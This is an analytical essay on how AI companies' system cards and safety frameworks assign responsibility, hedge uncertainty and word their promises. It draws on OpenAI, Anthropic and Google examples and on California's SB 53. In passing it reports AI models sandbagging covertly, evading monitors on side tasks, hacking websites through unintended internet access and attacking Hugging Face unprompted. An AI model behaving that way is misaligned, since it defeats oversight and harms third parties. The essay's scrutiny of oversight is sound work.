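OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers the model's capabilities first, then safeguards and threat modelling. The wording of its biological tests focuses almost entirely on the model. One test, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure GPT-6.2 Astra "can carry out on its own". OpenAI rated the model High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

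OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a chapter on the company's own use of the model, but it takes up less than a page, while the chapters on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model fill about fifty. Page counts partly reflect how many tests there were to report, and nobody has a benchmark for a company's internal decisions. Still, the card contains very little information about how OpenAI's staff used the model before release.

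Anthropic puts more weight on who the user is. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, for the general public, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable's safeguards "guard against misuse" and that organisations doing beneficial research can apply for access to Mythos. If the same model suits a vetted laboratory but not the public, its safety depends partly on who uses it.

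Google's documents for Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer the newest Gemini model, are closer to OpenAI's. The report that defines Google's critical capability levels covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and "harmful manipulation", as Samadi describes. The report classes manipulation as a model capability, though it could just as easily be described as something a propagandist does with a model. Google lists intended uses and known limitations in the short model card.

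### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company is describing the risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon. If it writes that "the model can give a novice meaningful help", outsiders get a claim they can test, but they don't learn how the novice would obtain materials, which safeguards were on during the test, or who decided that this amount of help was tolerable.

Testing a model without its safeguards can completely change the result. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, examined several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the separate filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full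 safeguards had refused all along. Within about two weeks, the question of whether GPT-6.2 Astra helps people evade screening therefore had at least two correct answers, depending on which filters were on and what OpenAI had changed.

The company could instead write that "terrorists might misuse the model". Meta's threat scenarios have this form, with "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" as the threat. The natural response to such a threat is to ban these people, filter their requests and check who is asking. Readers are then less likely to ask why the model could help terrorists at all, or whether the company trained it to be good at biology because drug companies will pay for it. They may also overlook harm that nobody intends, such as an AI agent making a dangerous mistake with laboratory equipment.

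A third version would be "suppliers of genetic material do not screen every order". This places the risk in the model's surroundings, and better screening would also help against attackers who never use AI. But this wording shifts the work, and probably the expense, from the developer to others. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour such defences, concede that the defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. A reader who focuses on suppliers may not ask whether the developer should contribute, or whether it should have restricted the model until screening improved.

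A real example of the fourth framing came in August 2026, when Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked biology requests about 85% less often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the aim was to stop blocking harmless requests, and that Anthropic still barred "dual-use" work, which can serve both medicine and weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology. The blocking of harmless requests fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a model without context will refuse too much. When Anthropic is the subject of the verb, a reader can ask who approved the change, what evidence they had, how many dangerous requests now get through and what would make the company reverse it.

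Those questions are useful, but this framing also leaves things out. "Anthropic cut the blocks by 85%" sounds alarming to someone who doesn't know what the model can do or how many of the blocked requests were harmless. If nearly all the blocked requests came from students and researchers, the cut may have been overdue.

### Products built on the models

Outsiders have particularly little information about the surroundings. The AI Agent Index, a project led by University of Cambridge researchers, examined 30 prominent AI agents using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents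 and no results from outside testers for 23. The researchers consider 13 of the agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those.

Leon Staufer, who led the update, said that many developers concentrate on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent they build on it. The agent's planning, tools, memory and policies all affect what it does. Web browsers that act for the user had the largest gaps, with 64% of the safety information missing, compared with 43% for chat products. These figures describe only what companies publish. Some companies may test their products without releasing the results, but outside overseers can't use unpublished results.

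There is still a good case for concentrating on the model. A developer can measure a model's capabilities before release but can only guess who will use it and what they will connect it to. One set of results is also relevant to many products, since almost all the index's agents from outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. And if a model can't help with a weapon even when testers remove its safeguards and try hard to draw the ability out, its users' intentions matter much less.

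The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited worked well for weaker models. OpenAI relied on it until 2025, writing in its framework that its models' "own limitations" had made it confident they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. It warned in the same document that this was about to change. Meta's high-risk finding for Muse Spark and OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it has. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, capability test results are a reason to look more closely at safeguards, users and settings.

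Uncertainty about the future also can't explain why a safety document leaves out the company's own products. A company that builds a browser agent chooses the agent's tools and permissions and can test the complete product before launch, as Meta did with Meta AI. Its managers have usually made their decisions about the release by the time the system card comes out, so the company doesn't have to predict them.

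## Telling informative hedges from evasive ones in system cards

When a company assigns responsibility for a risk, it also has to tell readers how sure it is. In the executive summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic holds one judgement "with some uncertainty", calls one test result "inconclusive" and offers another as "weak evidence". Software can count such phrases, with many errors, but a count doesn't distinguish those that help a reader from those that only protect the writer.

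### Blurring a claim or stepping back from it

*On Hedging in Physician-Physician Discourse* (1982), by Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk, divides the hedges hospital doctors use with one another into approximators and shields. An approximator changes the claim itself, as when a doctor calls a patient's feet "sort of blue" instead of "blue". A shield changes only how committed the speaker is to the claim, as in "I think his feet were blue" or "according to the nurse, his feet were blue".

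System cards contain both approximators, which make a claim less exact, and shields, which present it as someone's view. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards meant "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks", where "sufficiently" is an approximator. When Anthropic writes "We believe these mitigations make catastrophic risk in this category low", "We believe" is a shield. Another sentence in the same Anthropic card uses both, reporting an outside group's view that biologists without specialist training, helped by the model, "largely overcome the expertise gap". Attributing the view to the group is a shield, but Anthropic removes it by adding "which we share", while keeping the approximator "largely". Readers should ask for a number or definition when they see an approximator, and for the evidence behind the opinion when they see a shield.

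Ken Hyland's *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998) gives three main reasons why scientists hedge: to state a finding no more strongly than the data allow, to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong, and to leave colleagues room to disagree. One "may" can serve all three purposes, so nobody can reliably sort hedges by motive. Scientists also write for referees, who object when a paper claims too much, while a company can publish a system card without satisfying any referee.

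### Four questions

A practical test of a hedge is whether it specifies what is uncertain, why, how uncertain it is, and what would settle the matter. "The model may pose some risk" does none of these. This invented example meets all four criteria: "The model completed six of ten virus-assembly tasks, and our threshold is eight, but testers had only two days, so we will repeat the test over two weeks before release."

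The table applies the questions to six real sentences. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the one about Claude Mythos 5.2, and the news site Transformer quotes the one about GPT-6 Astra. Each score applies only to the sentence itself. A card can run to 200 pages and may answer the question elsewhere, so a low score is a reason to keep reading before calling the card evasive.

| Model and date | Wording | What? | Why? | How much? | What would settle it? |
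|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Test teams' problems were "not necessarily attributable to model capability" | Yes | Yes, it blames products and tools | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | If the model covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it" | Yes | No | Partly, "likely" | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | On a test of running influence campaigns, "we classify this result as inconclusive" | Yes | Yes, the test seems too easy and its targets were simulated | Partly, the score was in the threshold's range | Partly, a harder test with human targets |
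| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" | Yes | No | No | Partly, finding one |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Safeguards "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks" | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "we cannot rule out that further testing will show" it passed a threshold | Yes | No | No | Yes, further testing |

The GPT-5.6 phrase is the least informative. Minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, whereas "sufficiently" means small enough, and OpenAI doesn't say for whom. However, the phrase comes from an introduction to a long account of the safeguards.

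The hedge about influence campaigns is the most informative, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. When tested without its safeguards, the model scored in the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic then discounted the result, citing flaws in its own test. Those flaws may be real, but the executive summary mentions no extra safeguard in response. A company can answer every question in its hedge and still carry on as before, so an overseer also needs to look at what the company did about the uncertainty.

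Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models contains a different kind of informative hedge. Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its cybersecurity threshold but had passed an earlier alert level, and that a revised version might reach the threshold within a few months. Readers could tell from this that the models' cyber capabilities were increasing, and roughly how fast. Google's later statement that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of its critical levels contains no hedge.

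### "Cannot rule out" and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model needed the company's stronger safeguards. Anthropic's safety framework at the time required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that passed a threshold for helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had needed only ASL-2.

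In the card, Anthropic describes step by step how it decided to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. One internal team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Opus 4 had done better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers found it "qualitatively" different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model passed the threshold but couldn't clearly rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action".

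Given the same test results, Anthropic could have truthfully written that it had no conclusive evidence that Opus 4 passed the threshold, and released the model under ASL-2. Instead, it treated the undecided case as a dangerous one and took on the burden of its own uncertainty by applying ASL-3 safeguards. When Anthropic repeated a set of plainly harmful biology requests with ASL-3 switched on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer the model had given before.

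Readers can't tell from "cannot rule out" whether the chance was 5% or 60%. Anthropic was also cautious about how it released the model, but released it before finishing the tests that might have settled the question.

Sixteen months after the "provisional" wording, Anthropic was still unsure about a similar threshold, now called CB-1, and its card for Mythos 5.1 expressed three different levels of confidence. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". In the findings, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model does, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. After the test results, it writes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The inconsistency matters little in practice because the safeguards are the same under all three wordings, and the most confident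 wording reflects worst on the model. But anyone quoting the card could pick whichever wording suited their argument.

OpenAI's hedge about GPT-6 Astra worked as an early warning. Before releasing the model, OpenAI wrote that early test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It also defined that level, which a model reaches if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. By 3 September 2026, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical.

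### "No evidence that"

With "we have not found evidence of a jailbreak", the burden of proof lies the other way. (A jailbreak is a way of talking a model out of its safeguards.) The model counts as free of the flaw until somebody finds it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If *p* is the chance that the flaw existed before anyone looked, and *d* is the chance that the tests would find it if it did, then the chance that it exists after a clean result is

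p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A system card can truthfully say "We found no evidence" of a flaw whether its tests were strong or weak. Suppose there was a 20% chance of the flaw before testing. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the tests would catch the flaw nine times out of ten, but only to about 17% if they would catch it one time in five.

OpenAI's admission that it would "likely" miss covert sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by Astra suggests that *d* is below one half. In that case, a clean result could not bring a 20% suspicion below about 11%. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked.

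Anthropic also gives a reason to discount one of its own clean results. Its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging". In the next paragraph of the summary, it ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it takes as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Quoting the first finding without the second would be misleading. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes problems that Anthropic failed to notice at the time. During one evaluation, Anthropic's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only after OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back.

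"No evidence" can still be informative, but it is evasive when the company doesn't describe its search. For the jailbreak claim, Anthropic has separate sections on its internal and external attempts to break the safeguards, so a reader can form some view of *d*.

OpenAI dealt with the problem more directly in its system card for o1, a reasoning model from 2024. It said its tests gave a lower bound on risk, because more prompting, further training or better supporting software could bring out abilities that the testers had missed. Unlike most hedges, this one explains why the result is uncertain and in which direction it is probably wrong. Strictly, the tests give a lower bound on ability rather than risk, because safeguards can make the real risk smaller than tests of the model without them suggest.

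The hedge also undercuts the conclusion OpenAI drew from the tests. The company rated o1 "medium" overall, and its framework at the time allowed a model's release only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower. To justify the release, OpenAI had to show that o1 was at most medium, which a lower bound cannot do without some estimate of how much the tests had missed.

### What "very low" means

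Some institutions that depend on verbal estimates have assigned numbers to the words they use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors one scale, and a 2015 directive gives American intelligence analysts another.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (US) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
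| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

American concern about vague expressions of probability goes back to 1951, when analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who shared responsibility for the warning, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about a 65% chance. The colleagues who had agreed on the wording gave him figures from 20% to 80%.

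A published scale for probability terms helps only partly. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood sentences from IPCC reports. Interpretations varied widely and were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so readers took "very likely" to mean less likely, and "very unlikely" to mean more likely, than it was supposed to. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

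Anthropic's verbal risk levels, such as the "very low" sabotage risk in its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, have no numbers attached. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low" with another phrase from Anthropic's report, that the models "do not pose a significant risk", but "significant" is also ambiguous. A reader used to statistics may take "no significant risk" to mean that a test detected no effect, and a small test can easily miss even a large effect.

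Anthropic said it gave no figure because it didn't think anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. That is a fair objection to "0.3%", but a weaker one to a range or a ceiling such as "below one in a thousand". Borrowing the IPCC's likelihood terms wouldn't help much, because the lowest band covers everything up to 1%. It wouldn't separate a 1% chance of global catastrophe from a one-in-a-million chance, which people might accept far more readily.

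Without numbers, one label can cover different levels of risk. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 posed "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The comparison is useful, but a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. The labels are also easy to confuse. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the label used in the body.

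In August Anthropic deliberately raised the rating to "low", a change it attributes to "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. As Mowshowitz reads the August report, the argument itself still supported "very low", and Anthropic raised the rating because it was less sure of the argument. That is a valid reason to raise a rating. If the risk is 0.1% when the argument is sound and 5% when it's flawed, a company that is 99% sure of its argument should put the overall risk at about 0.15%, and one that is 90% sure should put it at about 0.6%, four times as high. But readers can't tell from a single word whether the danger grew or the company became less certain about it. American intelligence analysts have to distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that judgment, and may not state both in the same sentence.

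In the headings of the August report, Anthropic also combines several verbal estimates into a stronger one. It concludes that severe hidden misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely", based on four arguments, two of which make it "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Weaker claims can support a stronger one if they are independent. Starting from even odds, if each of two arguments alone would lower the chance to 30%, both together lower it to about 16%. An American analyst could call that "very unlikely", while an IPCC author could only call it "unlikely". If the two arguments share a weakness, such as a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, the second adds little and the chance stays nearer 30%. Readers need at least rough figures to check whether the conclusion follows.

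A verbal risk level such as "very low" can be informative if the writer states the evidence for it. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This shows readers what would change METR's mind, and that nobody had this evidence on the day of release. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of AI automating research was "very low".

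Numbers make this sort of disagreement easier. In September, Anthropic gave as one reason for not applying a threshold on automated research that it did not see "a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress. By November, according to Mowshowitz, METR had estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic again declined to apply the threshold to Mythos 5.2. If the company had written only that it saw no "substantial" acceleration, there would have been no figure to compare with METR's estimate. Mowshowitz had to ask what higher score would have triggered the next threshold for biological weapons, because the results alone didn't make that clear.

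### Whether criticism of hedging rewards overconfidence

If critics treat every hedge as an evasion, companies have a reason to stop hedging, and readers will be worse off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most coverage of the August report led with the change from "very low" to "low", though it considers the facts in its own headline more serious. A company that saw this coverage might conclude that admitting more doubt leads to bad headlines.

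An unhedged claim can also mislead more than a hedged one. According to Transformer, OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In the system card, the company conceded that it would probably fail to catch the model underperforming on purpose. The second statement is more useful, but a critic who looked only for hedges would penalise it and not the first.

The four questions should apply to confident claims too. A reader can ask how much more aligned Astra is than its rivals, on what measure, and what result would show that it isn't. The same questions apply to Google's statement about Gemini 3 Pro. An assertion that answers none of them should score no better than "sufficiently minimize".

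Companies may also overestimate how much trust they would lose by being candid. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. People who saw a figure with a numerical range trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, if at all, and most of the loss came when the text expressed the uncertainty in words alone. The topics included unemployment and migration, so the result may not apply to a business customer choosing between two AI models.

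## Reading the promises in safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company makes promises about what it will do. Since January 2026, a company that breaks these promises can face fines in California. Many of them look firm but leave unclear who has to do what, and when.

### Seven parts of a promise

A reader can check who acts in a promise, how binding the modal verb is, what the action is, what triggers it, who decides whether a model has met the trigger, when the company must act, and what exceptions the promise allows. The table lists these details for two promises. One comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, which the company was still applying in September 2026. The other comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

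| Part | OpenAI, on models with "Critical" hacking ability | Anthropic, on models that could help make known types of biological or chemical weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody named, but clearly OpenAI | "We" |
| Modal verb | None; "halt" is a command, in a column headed "guidelines" | "will" |
| Action | "halt further development" | "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections |
| Trigger | The model can, for example, exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training |
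| Who decides | An internal advisory group, with the final decision left to OpenAI's leadership | Not in the clause |
| Deadline | None for starting; the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" good enough safeguards | None; the duty is continuous |
| Exceptions | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them | "Specifics may change" |

"Halt" is the strongest verb in the table, but it applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards, which is less work than building them. Elsewhere, the framework requires working safeguards while OpenAI develops a Critical model, so the company couldn't fairly claim to have kept this promise just by listing safeguards. "Further development" is vaguer, since it could mean training that one model or all work on models that capable, including safety tests.

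Anthropic names itself in its promise and sets a baseline by requiring its filters to be "at least as robust" as its first set. When it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters in August, it didn't necessarily break this promise, because "robust" seems to refer to how hard the filters are to get around, not how much they block. Checking whether Anthropic kept the promise would require results from attempts to get around the filters before and after the change.

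The main difficulty with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is working out who decides whether to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, Google DeepMind has pledged to pause if a model approaches a red line. The institute asks for thresholds that outsiders can measure, and finds it unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A pledge to pause commits a company to little if outsiders can't tell when it applies or who makes the decision. The institute also lists Google DeepMind among four companies that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

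### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework lists its cybersecurity rules in a table, with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company puts a model rated High into "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with that rating.

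Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rule. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group considered the High rating enough to trigger the requirement and said the company didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before deployment.

OpenAI's answer depends on the neighbouring column, which describes the danger from models that could get around sandboxes and monitoring. The sentence there begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful steps without human direction. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only when a model had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. It conceded that the framework's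 wording was "ambiguous" and said the card was meant to clarify it.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. The only reason the risk column gives for guarding against a misaligned model involves long-range autonomy. If each safeguard exists to deal with the risk beside it, a model without that autonomy doesn't need this one. But the condition appears in the explanation and not in the rule, so the rule as written still applies to such a model.

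Other passages in the framework also count against OpenAI. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High, though the column heading, "Potential response", weakens this a little. OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it might make to show that it has adequate safeguards against a misaligned model. It could therefore have met the requirement by arguing in a safeguards report, with evidence, that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. Instead, it used that argument to claim that the requirement didn't apply.

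The evidence about autonomy was also thin. OpenAI said that it had no definitive test and relied on "proxy evaluations" and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also treated similar uncertainty in opposite ways, which seems hardest to defend. It applied the High threshold for hacking as a precaution, despite having no "definitive evidence" that the model reached it. It also lacked definitive evidence about long-range autonomy, but assumed that the model fell short.

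The clause is triggered by "large-scale internal deployment", meaning use by OpenAI's own staff, rather than by the public release that set off the complaint. This causes a problem for both sides. The release date is public, but outsiders can't see how many employees were using the model before then, and the clause doesn't specify how many would count as "large-scale".

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release. This is a strong point, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have amended it at any time. Instead, it published its interpretation along with the model, so nobody outside could object before the interpretation took effect. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, so that the drafter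 doesn't gain by being unclear. A safety framework isn't a contract, but the same reasoning applies.

### What California's law adds

SB 53, the California law that took effect in January 2026, gives these promises legal force. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. It defines catastrophic risks as risks of incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

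The law lets each company decide most of what its safety framework says. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the standard as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". He said the company must also be honest about the plan and change it when necessary. A company is therefore allowed to weaken a promise but not to break it, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

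A reader also has to find out which document the company is legally required to follow. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary" and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI covers its duties under the California and EU laws in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If a promise appears only in a voluntary document, breaking it may not violate SB 53.

### Whether OpenAI's models were "Critical"

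OpenAI's promise to halt development came into question in July, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the break-in showed Critical hacking ability, the level at which OpenAI had promised to stop. (The writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Platformer asked OpenAI whether its models had reached that level and got no reply.

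A model is Critical if it meets either of the definition's two alternatives. Platformer quoted only the one about finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The July incident fits that alternative only partly. The models exploited an unknown flaw without human help, but one flaw isn't enough to show that they could do this in "many" systems or for flaws of "all severity levels".

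The other alternative fits better. It covers a model that needs only a broad goal to plan and carry out, from start to finish, "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". In July the agents planned and completed an attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Whether Hugging Face was "hardened" or the strategy "novel" is a matter of judgement. The framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI's own advisers and leaders, who would have to stop work if they decided that the attack met the definition.

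On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave a partial answer. The company wrote that "Previous models, including GPT‑5.6‑Sol" had been rated High, not Critical. Sol had taken part in the break-in, but the post doesn't mention the unreleased research model that did most of the damage, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI ever rated it. The post is mainly about Astra, a model that had no part in the incident and for which OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating.

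What OpenAI then did can be compared with "halt further development":

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It was pausing work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training went on |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
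| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical, and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains both September judgements, so OpenAI announced that Astra had met the trigger only when it could also announce that the safeguards were sufficient. It never publicly accepted that the promise to halt applied and that it had not yet met the conditions for continuing.

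In OpenAI's defence, it stopped a lot of training before it had decided that Astra was Critical, and a company trying to evade its promise would be unlikely to volunteer that it "cannot rule out" the rating. OpenAI also says it restarted the large run only after new safety and security requirements were in place, so it may well have satisfied the clause. Outsiders can't confirm this, because the framework never specified what a Critical standard would contain. OpenAI also describes its actions in milder terms than "halt", saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and "delayed parts of Astra's development".

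### OpenAI's new rules

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It doesn't seem to have done so in time. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. When OpenAI rated Astra two weeks later, it used the old definition.

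OpenAI had already introduced some new rules, though, including one that is much easier to check than the promise to halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". This promise has an actor, an action, a trigger and a deadline. It also reverses the burden of proof, since staff who are unsure are expected to pause.

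The phrase "are expected to" is the weak part, because it describes a norm and leaves open what happens if a team carries on. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) omits this detail, reporting that in such cases "the flagged process is immediately halted". News reports can make a promise sound firmer than the company did, so it is worth checking the original wording before accusing anyone of breaking it.

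In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, at least in ambition. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it or anyone else continues a frontier training run of this kind. This agentless passive leaves out who would impose the requirement, and it matters a good deal whether that is OpenAI's management or a government. OpenAI added that the documents would ideally be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but it called these an "aspirational north star". By mid-November the company had turned some of this into a rule. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model now has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

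Rules like these also depend on the people who apply them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. A framework can keep assigning work to a group long after a reorganisation has changed its members, and readers won't be able to tell from its wording.

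### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the most debated change to any safety framework. The previous version was 2.2 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025).

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy is | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" |
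| The standard | Keeping risks "below acceptable levels" | An "aim to make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs" |
| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, under a clause in a footnote | Anthropic promises some safeguards regardless, and recommends stricter ones to the whole industry |

The old opening describes something Anthropic would not do unless it met a condition, while the new one describes an aim. Weighing benefits against drawbacks permits a large risk if the benefits are large enough.

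The grammar of the stricter measures changed as well. Version 3 lists Anthropic's plans in one column, mostly beginning "We will", and recommendations for the industry in another, where the subject is "A frontier developer" and the verb is "should". Anthropic is a frontier developer, so the recommendations apply to it too, but the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Protection against theft by the most capable governments, for example, now appears only as a recommendation.

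*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a centre that studies AI governance, gives the fullest account of the change. They describe the earlier promise to pause as less solid than it looked. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise had been conditional from the start, but the condition was in a footnote. Many readers took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

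Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses its own chance to do safety research. It also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to take very expensive precautions or stop. Any strict promise has this weakness if the company that bears the burden also decides whether the trigger applies, and OpenAI's promise to halt is another example.

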